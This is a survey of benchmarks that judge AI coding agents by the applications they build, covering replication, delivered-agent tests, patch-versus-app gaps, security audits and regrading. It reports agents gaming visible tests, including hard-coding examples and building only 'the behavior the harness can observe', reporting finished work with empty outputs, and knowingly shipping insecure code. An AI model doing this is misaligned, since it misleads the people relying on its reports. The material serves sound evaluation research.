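In SWE-Recreation, agents receive a running website or Android app, but no specification, and have to build a copy that behaves the same way. They see only the screen and act through a pointer and keyboard, or by tapping and typing on a phone. They can't read the page's code or its network traffic, and they aren't told which features matter.

The benchmark covers 54 real products, including Trello, Google Calendar and Minesweeper. For each one, a person explored the product and took 20 to 40 screenshots, GPT-6 Astra drafted a list of requirements from them, and a second person checked the list against the product. The agents never see the 1,446 requirements. The requirements leave out payments, multi-user features and live data because a copy on one machine can't reproduce them faithfully, so Vibe Code Bench is a better test of payments.

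A judge tries each requirement on the copy and gives 1 point if it works fully, 0.5 if it works partly, 0.25 for a placeholder that doesn't function, and 0 if it is broken. If a feature is supposed to save data, a full point requires evidence from before the change, after it, and after a reload or restart. The fidelity score is the average number of points per requirement.

Xu and colleagues compared five systems on 42 of the products. Kimi K3, running in Kimi Code, did best. It reproduced 22.9 percent of the requirements fully and 52.2 percent partly, and another 15.9 percent were placeholders. Its fidelity is therefore

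$$0.229 \times 1 + 0.522 \times 0.5 + 0.159 \times 0.25 \approx 0.530$$

An application can earn half the available credit even if fewer than half of its features work. A copy made entirely of placeholders would score 0.25, slightly below the 0.277 of the weakest system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Credit for partial work is more defensible than credit for placeholders, because a calendar that saves events but can't repeat them is a useful start.

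A feature may be missing because the agent never found it or because the agent found it but couldn't build it. To separate these causes, a second judge looked through screenshots from the exploration. It found evidence that Kimi K3 had reached 37.7 percent of the requirements, and the average credit on those was 0.598. So the agent seems to have explored too little and also built imperfect versions of what it saw. However, the judge saw only a sample of screenshots, and an agent could know how Trello works from its training without opening every menu.

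This test differs from requirement-to-application evaluation because the agent and the judge do not share a written requirement. A low score is fair evidence that an agent can't yet study a product and copy it, but weaker evidence about whether it could build the product from a clear description.

### AgentSWE and the delivered agent

Wang and colleagues judge a delivered AI agent by running it on new cases, because people will give it inputs that its builder never saw and the language model inside it can respond differently to the same input. An application such as Zeeter, by contrast, should do the same thing each time a user presses the same button.

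AgentSWE has 25 tasks. In ten, the coding agent must build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or repairs bugs in repositories. In another ten, it must add abilities to an existing agent product, and in the other five it must improve an agent's score on a known benchmark.

For the first two kinds, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions, see their results on the examples and revise them. The benchmark then freezes the delivered agent and runs it on six hidden cases, which also test parts of the requirement that the examples don't cover. All the delivered agents for one kind of task use the same language model, so differences between them come from how well the coding agents built them.

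A run scores zero if the delivered agent fails to start, takes too long or produces no readable result. Otherwise, a judge scores the result from 0 to 100 with a rubric based on the requirement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average for complete agents, 19.1, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the highest average for added abilities, 31.6. On the optimization tasks, no model closed an average of more than 5 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the tasks were deliberately ambitious.

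Of 270 hidden runs of newly created agents, 157 received an automatic zero, nearly always because of an error or a timeout. Other failures were less visible. One agent for writing documentation started and finished normally on every hidden case and reported that it was done, but left four of its five required output categories empty.

Scores on the examples greatly overstated how well the finished agents worked. Eleven of the newly created agents scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the two examples written into its code, so a judge that checked only those two cases would have approved it. Vibe Code Bench and JoyFrontBench avoid this kind of fitting by hiding the workflows and criteria from the agent.

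In a smaller experiment on two tasks, giving agents two examples instead of none raised the average score by 34 points on PDF translation and 29 points on making slides. Without examples, all three agents tested on PDF translation scored zero. Four examples were no better than two. The examples seem to help an agent understand what it has to deliver, but they don't help it cover the rest of the requirement.

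Wang and colleagues also told the coding agent to write extra test cases and run its work from start to finish. This is close to a direct test of the correlation in Vibe Code Bench. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on PDF translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 on slides, but with three builds per condition, both increases are within the normal variation between builds. Self-testing may still help, but telling these agents to do it did not make them reliable.

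## When the code score and the running application disagree

Testing a patch takes much less work than building, starting and using a whole application, but researchers can't rely on patch scores alone because the two kinds of score sometimes disagree badly. An agent that writes good patches can still build poor applications. It can also deliver software that passes every test of its behaviour but isn't what the customer asked for.

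### Similar patches, very different applications

Tran and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model with openly published weights, were only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench. On Vibe Code Bench, which tests whole web applications, Opus scored 57.6 percent and MiniMax 14.9 percent, a gap of 42.7 points.

The gap between Opus and MiniMax on SWE-bench depends on who ran the test. In February 2026, SWE-bench published results that used one simple agent program for every model. The gu-log blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists MiniMax slightly ahead in that run, by 75.8 percent to 75.6. Vals AI also used one program for both models on SWE-bench Verified, but there Opus with extended reasoning led by 4.0 points, 78.2 percent to 74.2. On Vibe Code Bench, Opus with extended reasoning scored 53.5 percent and led by 38.7 points. The fairest comparison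 is between these last two gaps, because Vals AI ran the same two models on both benchmarks.

The 38.7-point gap is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The 4.0-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the models may have been equally good at writing patches.

Other models show the same pattern:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Vibe Code Bench, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
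| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 20.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.4% | 1.2% |

Eleven models scored between 70 and 79 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on Vibe Code Bench ranged from 14.9 to 61.8 percent. The models' order was still similar on both benchmarks. Across the 15 models with both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among those eleven, it falls to about 0.67. A model's SWE-bench Verified score was therefore a fair guide to its rank in building applications, but a poor guide to the size of the gap between models.

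### What could explain the gap

Both models ran in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and in OpenHands on Vibe Code Bench. A better agent program therefore can't have made up for a weaker model, as it can when companies test their models in their own programs, which is common on SWE-bench. MiniMax may still suit one of these programs better than the other. The choice of program does affect scores, since GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent in OpenAI's own Codex. But an effect of that size would explain less than a fifth of the extra 35 points on Vibe Code Bench. Lack of time wasn't the cause either, because MiniMax used an average of 51 minutes of the five hours allowed.

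A ceiling on SWE-bench could also hide a difference between models, because two that solve nearly everything must have similar scores. Vals AI's results by difficulty make this unlikely for Opus and MiniMax. On the 42 tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, Opus solved 43 percent and MiniMax 38, so both had plenty of room to do better, yet they were only two tasks apart. With so few tasks, the true gap could be as large as 26 points, but that is still well below 38.7. If faulty tests made a sixth of all SWE-bench tasks impossible for both models, the overall gap on the rest would only rise from 4.0 points to 4.8.

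Newer models have reached the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0 percent and six other models had scored at least 95 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

Prior exposure might have narrowed the SWE-bench gap, since a weaker model that remembers a fix can score as well as a stronger one that works it out. SWE-rebench helps check this because its tasks come from recent pull requests. AI-Radar (2026) reports that Opus solved 51.7 percent of 48 new tasks and MiniMax 39.6 percent. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* report for February, which covers the following round, gives 65.3 and 54.6 percent of 57 tasks. These gaps of 11 to 12 points are larger than the 4.0-point gap on SWE-bench, which is consistent with exposure having helped MiniMax on the older tasks. However, the samples are small, and the new tasks may differ in other ways.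 Even if exposure explains the whole increase, about 27 of the 38.7 points remain unexplained.

Much of the remainder probably reflects different skills. SWE-bench Verified tests only changes to existing projects, and according to software developer Simon Willison, 231 of its 500 tasks come from Django. In these projects, other people have already chosen the structure, and the agent has to find the right place for a small change. An agent that starts from nothing has to design the database, build the sign-up page, connect the two and keep every later page consistent with them.

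Small differences in reliability also grow when a model has to build a whole application. Suppose a workflow needs 30 separate things to work, each independent of the others. A model that gets each one right 97.9 percent of the time would pass about 53 percent of its workflows, while one that gets each right 93.8 percent of the time would pass about 15 percent, so a four-point difference per step becomes a 38-point difference per workflow. But the second model makes three times as many mistakes per step, whereas MiniMax failed only 1.2 times as many SWE-bench tasks as Opus. This effect alone therefore can't explain the gap, and MiniMax must also have been relatively worse at the things an application needs.

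One of those things may be vision, since MiniMax was among the models that had to test without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had vision and still trailed Opus by more than 21 points on Vibe Code Bench, despite scoring slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified. The published scores can't show how much of MiniMax's deficit came from lack of vision, weak planning, little knowledge of web development or a bad fit with OpenHands. Separating these causes would require running the same models on the same application tasks in several agent programs, with and without screenshots.

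### Passing the tests without delivering the library

Ma and colleagues studied the opposite disagreement. They asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users can sort the table's columns, drag them wider, select rows and move around with the arrow keys. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to produce a version for Angular, another such framework.

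The customer in this case is another programmer. The instructions required a "production-grade Angular component library" whose parts other applications could reuse, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification, so they could look up any detail of how the table should behave.

A library has no screen of its own, so someone has to write a small demonstration application that uses it, and the tests operate that application. Ma and colleagues prepared 222 such browser tests, and the original passes all of them.

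They tested GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works from the command line, with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs:

- No tests. The agent had to check its own work and decide when it was finished.
- Tests with a warning. The agent could run the 222 tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and result but not its code. The instructions said to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".
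- Tests without the warning. The instructions left out that caution and some advice on how to work. They told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Ma and colleagues then audited the delivered code to check whether the demonstration used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. Sometimes the demonstration contained its own copy of a feature while the library's version was unused, and sometimes the library had no version at all.

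Each entry in the table below gives the number of tests passed in one run, followed in brackets by how many of the four features were unused or missing in the library.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Tests with a warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Tests without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

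Agents without access to the tests built real libraries that failed 33 to 74 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but 7 of the 12 left part of the library unused or missing. In the twelfth run, which scored 161, the agent looked at the tests' help page but never ran them. It delivered a real but incomplete library, like the agents that had no tests.

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then reran that feature's tests. They compared a GPT-5.5 run and a Claude run that had both scored 222 before the change. With resizing disabled, all 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in the Claude run. The researchers also disabled all 12 features that the audit had marked as unused, and the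 test results never changed.

The agents' notes suggest how this happened. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another, it put the entire table in a single 1,758-line file and created no library folder. Claude usually kept its library working but neglected what the tests didn't cover. In all three runs without the tests, it included the file needed to publish the library and wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own, but it did neither in any of its six runs with the tests.

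The study tested two agents on one task, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. It is also weak evidence about the warning's effect. Two of six runs went wrong with the warning and five of six without it, but chance could easily produce that difference, and the instructions also differed in other ways.

The agents with tests and those without differed in more than the tests. None of the agents without tests built a demonstration, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of a feature, and the researchers wrote small applications to connect those six libraries to the tests. Some of the unused code may therefore come from asking one agent to write both the library and its demonstration. The three runs in which features were missing altogether still count against the agents, because a programmer who wanted those features would have found nothing to reuse.

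In most of the application benchmarks described earlier, the agent never sees the judge's checks, so it is most like the agents without tests. The danger is greater when a developer lets an agent run the acceptance tests while it works, as many developers do. The danger also depends on what the customer wants. If the customer only wants a table on a page, a demonstration with all the code inside is acceptable.

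### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

Even when an agent delivers the right kind of software, other people may have to read and change it later. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't make an application maintainable, secure or well documented, and they didn't evaluate any of these qualities.

The clearest evidence on maintainability comes from two studies of patches by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the earlier one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time.

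METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. One of the four also had a fault in its main function that the tests didn't detect. The reviewers estimated that the four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each.

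The agent had therefore saved some time, but less than you would expect from a passing score. The reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had merged all the human fixes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them.

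That 68 percent shows how much maintainers' decisions vary, so METR used it as a baseline:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 50 percent. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the SWE-bench score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

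The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults in behaviour, which better tests or a good runtime judge could catch. Poor code is the only one that requires someone to read the patch. Only part of the 24-point gap is therefore evidence for inspecting code.

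METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of the problems. OpenAI found overly narrow tests far more often in its audit, but it had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing.

METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise their work after a review. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the problems and that the results don't show a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind the models of late 2026. METR found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference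 was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

### Security flaws in working applications

Many security flaws leave an application working normally for everyone who uses it as intended. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications. Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, had written at least 90 percent of the code in each.

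Two coding agents searched the source code for flaws, each using two sets of security instructions. Another agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each suspected flaw and tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of the researchers then examined every remaining report and counted a flaw only if both considered it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two thirds of them critical or high severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 percent) had at least one confirmed flaw.

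One application's sign-in code looked up the user's email address and logged the user in without checking the password, with a comment to add the check later. A judge would miss this flaw by testing only the correct password, but would find it in seconds by also trying a wrong one. Other flaws are harder to find by clicking. In another application, the agent added an access check for a new group of server functions but left 11 older functions open. The pages would look the same to an ordinary user, but an attacker could call the open functions directly.

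More than half of the flaws (55.5 percent) broke what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules. These are requirements the user didn't state but any safe version of the application must meet, such as checking permissions on the server. Breaking these rules often has no visible effect.

The study has no matching set of human-written applications, so it doesn't show that agents write less secure ones than people do. The researchers also didn't test whether each application did everything its owner wanted, so some of the 200 might have failed a runtime judge anyway. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) addresses the second limitation by examining code that had passed functional tests, and more than 70 percent of that code contained exploitable vulnerabilities.

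Reading the code would reveal many of these flaws, but it can't replace running the application. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks assessing only source code and a page's first appearance may give credit for functions that no user can reach. The blocked draw pile in WebGameBench's card game was one such function.

### Putting these qualities in the requirement

People who favour judging the running application can reply that none of this counts against their method. If a customer wants secure, reusable or maintainable software, the requirement should say so, and a separate check should cover it. A judge who tests only what the requirement mentions hasn't made a mistake.

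Deng and colleagues have some evidence that asking for production-ready code can reduce flaws. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent repeat the job under eight set-ups. With a short, non-expert request, the agent reintroduced the flaw in 25.7 percent of runs. The rate fell to 11.0 percent when the request also said that the code should be ready for production, and to 11.9 percent when the agent had a set of reusable security instructions. A stronger model did no better than the original, and asking the agent to review its changes made little difference.

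A longer request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7 percent. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details more literally and used its own judgment about security less. Benchmarks with a frozen requirement usually have detailed specifications. If Deng and colleagues are right, a specification that describes every page but never mentions security may encourage the same behaviour.

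In about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw returned, the agent had acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

Evaluators can also check each quality separately. *DualGauge* (2025) does this for short programs by deriving two sets of tests from the same specification, one for functionality and one for security. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave the agent security requirements as well. On 59 DualGauge tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent. The share that passed every functionality and security test rose from 20.3 to 30.5 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

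Farinha also used BaxBench, which asks for the server side of an application, tests its functions and then attacks it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one solution for each of 28 tasks under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Passed the functional tests | Also resisted every attack | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Task and general security requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
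| Task and the weaknesses that the attacks would target | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The rise from 65 to 86 percent is misleading by itself. General security requirements produced only one more solution that was both working and secure, because five fewer solutions worked. In four of the six tasks that the model newly failed, its code was stricter than the functional tests expected. One solution required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another rejected a login request because the test included a field that the specification didn't list.

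Those failures are partly caused by the tests. If a requirement calls for strong passwords, a functional test shouldn't use a weak one. Adding security to a requirement therefore means revising the functional tests to match, or agents will lose points for meeting the requirement. This is easier when the agent's work and every check are based on the same frozen requirement.

Naming the weaknesses in advance worked best, with 23 solutions that were both working and secure, but it helps only with weaknesses that somebody has thought of. In one task, the general requirements didn't cover a kind of text pattern that can tie up a server for a long time, and the solution failed the test for it. Farinha's study is small, and he designed both the security requirements and the tool that delivers them, so other researchers need to repeat it.

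Requirements can also cover maintainability. According to AI Beat (2026), Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours on the tasks. They wrote down what they would require before merging a change, including correct behaviour and no damage to existing features. Such a rubric makes a maintainer's standards explicit, but someone still has to read the code to judge its quality. Code inspection is therefore still justified, as a separate check with its own score.

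An evaluation needs to check the qualities it asks for. Ma and colleagues asked for a reusable library in all 18 runs, yet seven agents left some or all of it missing or unused. A judge could have caught this by building a second small application from the library alone, as the real customer, a programmer, would. The researchers did nearly the same thing for the six agents that had no tests.

A judge can test security in a similar way, by trying wrong passwords and requesting other users' data. Maintainability is harder to test through use, because the problems with badly organised code appear only when somebody has to change it.

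## What separating requirement, delivery and judgment gains

Asking for secure or reusable software helps only if the agent and the judge work from the same request. WebGameBench ensures this by separating three jobs, and each separation reduces a different error. A specification defines the task, the coding agent delivers an application through a standard procedure, and a judge that took no part in building the application uses it. Benchmarks for coding agents often mix these jobs, according to You and colleagues.

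### One requirement for every agent

If the standard can shift, two agents may in effect be judged on different tasks. Suppose a person judges several Breakout games and the first has sound effects. The judge may come to expect them and mark down the next game for being silent, although nobody asked for sound. An AI judge that starts each game afresh won't carry over that expectation, but without a written standard it would have to decide each time what a good Breakout game needs, and its answer could change. A frozen requirement holds every agent to the same standard.

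Benchmarks differ in how much they keep the same for every agent. WebGameBench's judge draws up its own checks from the specification, so it might test what happens at the edge of the screen in one agent's game and not in another's. Vibe Code Bench also fixes the checks, so every agent's version of Zeeter is tested on the same ten workflows. This removes one source of variation, but any mistakes in the checks remain until someone corrects them. In November 2026, Vals AI corrected or removed steps that were ambiguous or impossible to complete. Until then, all the models had been tested on the same faulty steps, which is fair only if the faults lowered each model's score equally.

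An agent doesn't have to see the whole requirement at the start. In *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user reveals requirements during a coding session. A first-time contributor to a project might ask for a bug fix, then ask the agent to keep its changes separate from other unfinished work, and later request an explanation of the repair. Before any agent starts, the benchmark fixes each requirement, the condition for revealing it and the criteria for accepting it. The simulated user can choose the wording but can't add a grading condition. Two agents may therefore learn of a requirement at different times and still be judged by the same criteria.

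### Telling the agent's failures from the benchmark's

An application that doesn't open may be broken, or the benchmark may have started it incorrectly. Using the same delivery procedure for every agent makes these cases easier to tell apart, because a fault in the procedure should affect many agents' applications rather than just one.

WebGameBench gives every agent the same starting folder, tools and limits, and builds and serves every game the same way. Vibe Code Bench requires each application to include a Docker Compose file, which lists the programs that make up the application and how to start them. The evaluation software can then start any submission with the same command.

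Vals AI also tested its procedure before relying on it. Krishnan describes a small trial application that used each of the supplied services, such as the database and email. Once all the leading models could build it, Vals AI had good reason to think that later failures came from the models. It also found that the time limit stopped some models while they were still adding features, before they had prepared a version that would start. These models scored zero because they had no warning that time was running out, so Vals AI added one 30 minutes before the end.

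Even a fair delivery procedure adds some difficulty of its own, so the score partly measures how well an agent can follow that procedure. Vals AI reports that weaker models often got stuck on Docker's network settings, which they needed to connect the pages in the browser to the database. Among the five lowest-scoring models in the March study, 14 percent of applications never started. A customer who has to run the software needs the network settings to work, but one whose hosting company handles them would never encounter the problem.

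In You et al.'s benchmark, a game is UNUSABLE if the application itself causes a failure to install, build, start or open. A game is left unscored only if the judge or the deployment system failed, the saved evidence was corrupted, or the judge ran out of time and nobody could resolve the result.

The rule can be hard to apply. A tile-matching game built by Kimi K2.5 failed during installation because its lockfile, which records where to download each library, contained an address on a private server. You et al. count this as a failed delivery because a user could not have entered the game. That is right if the agent chose the address. But package managers usually write these addresses automatically, so if the benchmark had set up the agent's workspace to download from a private server, the benchmark would be at fault.

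### What the unscored games could change

Leaving out a game because the judge crashed is fairer to the agent than counting it as a failure, but it means that the agents' rates cover slightly different sets of games. The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let $N$ be the number of games in the benchmark, $n_{\text{scored}}$ the number with a valid label and $n_{\text{use}}$ the number labelled USABLE or EXCELLENT. The rate over all $N$ games is lowest if every unscored game was unusable and highest if every one was usable:

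$$\frac{n_{\text{use}}}{N} \;\le\; R_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \frac{n_{\text{use}} + (N - n_{\text{scored}})}{N}$$

Claude Opus 4.7 had 80 usable games out of 104 scored, and 7 more were unscored, so the limits are 80/111 and 87/111. The table gives the same calculation for the top four configurations.

| Configuration | Usable | Scored | Unscored | Published rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
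|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 104 | 7 | 76.9% | 72.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 100 | 11 | 73.0% | 65.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 110 | 1 | 63.6% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 107 | 4 | 63.6% | 61.3% | 64.9% |

The ranges for the two Opus models overlap, so the unscored games alone could reverse their order. If all seven of Opus 4.7's unscored games were unusable, Opus 4.6 would need only eight usable games among its eleven unscored games to take first place. But the missing labels can't move either model out of the top two, because Opus 4.6's lowest possible rate is above the highest possible rate of every configuration below it. These ranges account only for the missing labels, not for the added uncertainty from chance in the choice of games and in each build.

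The extremes are also unlikely. If each model did as well on its unscored games as on its scored games of the same difficulty, Opus 4.7's rate would be 76.6 percent and its lead over Opus 4.6, at 73.5 percent, would shrink from 3.9 points to 3.1.

That estimate assumes that whether a game goes unscored is unrelated to its quality, and the published counts give some reason to doubt this. Across all 14 configurations, 55 of 1,554 games have no score. The share is 1.3 percent at the two easier levels and 4.5 percent at the two harder ones, so leaving these games out probably slightly inflates the overall usable rates.

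The three Anthropic models account for 27 of the 55 unscored games, although an even spread would give them about 12. An excess that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A server failure while the judge was scoring those models' games could explain it. The games themselves could also be the cause, for example if they took unusually long to judge, and then the missing scores would partly reflect the agents' work.

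Vibe Code Bench counted judge timeouts as failures. If WebGameBench did the same with unscored games, every configuration would get its lowest possible rate, and Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 would grow from 3.9 points to 6.3. Neither rule is clearly right, so a benchmark should publish the number of unscored results for each agent, as You and colleagues do.

### Keeping the judge outside the agent's work

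An agent that can consult its judge while building may start trying to pass the evaluation rather than meet the requirement. WebGameBench prevents this within each attempt. The agent sees only the specification and the starting folder, gets one attempt, and receives no feedback from the judge.

Without this separation, agents can neglect whatever isn't checked, as several did with the library in the study by Ma and colleagues, or fit their work to the cases they can see, as some did in AgentSWE.

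Withholding all feedback from the agent also has drawbacks. AgentSWE's builders did much better on two tasks when they had examples to work from, and real customers try early versions and ask for changes.

PersonaCodeBench uses different evaluators during and after the session to try to keep the benefit of feedback. During the session, one evaluator tells the agent which requirements it hasn't met. Afterwards, one verifier checks the original coding task and another checks whether the agent met the user's requirements. A favourable verdict during the session lets the agent move on to the next request but doesn't count as a final pass. This stops a single lenient verdict during the session from becoming the result, but it protects the score less than giving no feedback would, because the feedback and the final decision rest on the same acceptance criteria.

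The separation also holds only within one attempt, because a developer can study published scores, adjust a model and submit the next version. Vibe Code Bench limits this by publishing 50 specifications for practice and calculating its scores from the other 50.

### Judging the same applications again

Once an agent has delivered its application, researchers can store it and judge it as often as they like. In a study by You and colleagues, the judge examined 43 stored games at three reasoning settings. Tran and colleagues have published the applications from their study, so other researchers can test them with a different judge.

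Repeated judging can also show whether a score varies because the agent built something different or because the judge reached different verdicts on the same build. Tran et al. tested this with six specifications and three models. In the first part, each model built each application five times, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined every build once. In the second, the judge examined one build of each application from each model five times. Each part produced 90 judged results. The table shows the average scores with their standard errors.

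| Model that built the applications | Five builds, each judged once | One build, judged five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

For all three models, rebuilding the applications changed the scores more than judging the same applications again. Using squared standard errors, Tran and colleagues estimate that building accounts for 92.5 percent of the variation for Gemini, 92.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 73.5 percent for Claude.

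These shares are slightly too high. The judge also examined each of the five builds, so the spread among them already includes some variation from the judge. If $g$ is the standard error across builds and $j$ the standard error across repeated judgings, a better estimate of the share due to building is

$$\frac{g^2 - j^2}{g^2}$$

This gives 92, 91 and 64 percent. Building is still the larger source of variation in scores for every model, but the judge accounts for more than a third of it for Claude. With only six applications, the difference between Claude and the other two models may be due to chance.

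The Gemini row also shows that a precise score can mislead. The stored applications scored 37.6 percent with little variation between repeated verdicts, yet Gemini's average over five builds was about half that score. The stored set seems to have been unusually good. Gemini trailed GPT-5.2 by about 14 points on that set, but by about 32 over five builds. Judging the stored set a hundred times would have measured those six applications more exactly without giving a better idea of what Gemini usually builds. Researchers with money for more runs should therefore usually spend it on new builds first.

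A stored application also needs the same surrounding software each time it runs. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), an update to a benchmark of long coding tasks, corrected "dependency drift", meaning changes over time in the outside libraries a task relies on. If researchers store only an application's own files, a library update could break it and make a later judge look stricter.

### The regrading of November 2026

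For version 1.1.1 of Vibe Code Bench, released on 23 November 2026, Vals AI applied new grading rules to the applications it had stored from each model's version 1.1 run. No model rebuilt its applications, so any change in those scores came from the grading.

Vals AI's pages include scores from before and after for two models. The earlier scores are in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the later ones are on the December leaderboard.

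| Model | Before regrading | After regrading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.26% | 78.73% | −11.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.35% | 75.30% | −15.1 points |

The share of failed workflows more than doubled for both models, and Fable 5.1 went from a practical tie to a lead of 3.4 points, although neither model's applications had changed.

Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in December with 83.52 percent, about 8 points ahead of Fable 5 under the same rules. Without the regrading, readers could easily have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse, because Fable 5's old score was 90.35 percent.

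Regrading was also much cheaper than rebuilding the applications. Building one application with Fable 5 cost $41.71 in model calls, or about $2,100 for the 50 test applications. Judging one now costs about $2, or about $100 for all 50.

Several parts of the grading changed at once:

- A newer model and newer browser software carried out the tests.
- A second model checked every reported failure against the screenshots and other evidence, and the failure counted only if the evidence supported it.
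- A workflow now had to pass every substep instead of 90 percent of them.
- Vals AI corrected or removed faulty test steps.

Vals AI attributes the lower scores to the stricter pass rule, which is plausible because the rule can turn a pass into a failure even when the substep verdicts stay the same. The second model and the corrected steps should mostly have raised scores by removing mistaken failures, so the pass rule may have lowered scores by more than the total drop. But the new testing agent could have been stricter or more lenient than the old one, and its effect can't be separated from the others using the published totals.

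Vals AI could measure the effect of the new pass rule without opening a browser, by applying the old 90 percent rule to the new substep verdicts. It could measure the effect of the new testing agent by running the old and new agents on the same stored applications, with the same steps and rule.

The previous update could not have used stored applications in this way. In February 2026, Vals AI clarified some specifications, including their instructions about accounts and logins, and had to run every model again from scratch because the old applications had been built to different specifications. Old applications can be reused only if the requirement stays the same, as when an update changes only the judging.

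A benchmark's version number is not always enough to identify a score. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports a score of 86.90 percent for the model on Vibe Code Bench in its announcement of 30 June and 81.33 percent in its results table, although both date from when version 1.1 was current. A reader would need to know which set of applications and which judging run produced each figure.

### Errors that remain

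When the agent and the judge work from the same requirement, a mistake in it affects both. Suppose a Breakout specification requires 500 points to win but has only 40 bricks worth 10 points each, so a player can score at most 400. An agent that follows the specification exactly delivers a game that nobody can win. If it sensibly lowers the target to 400, a strict judge might mark it down for breaking a written rule.

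Building each application once before testing any agent would expose such contradictions, as the engineers' reference games did in the game-engine study. WebGameBench's judge has no reference game. Only 12 of 95 attempts at the hardest games were usable, which could mean that the games were hard, that some of the seven specifications were flawed, or both. A working reference game for each specification would at least show that the task was possible.

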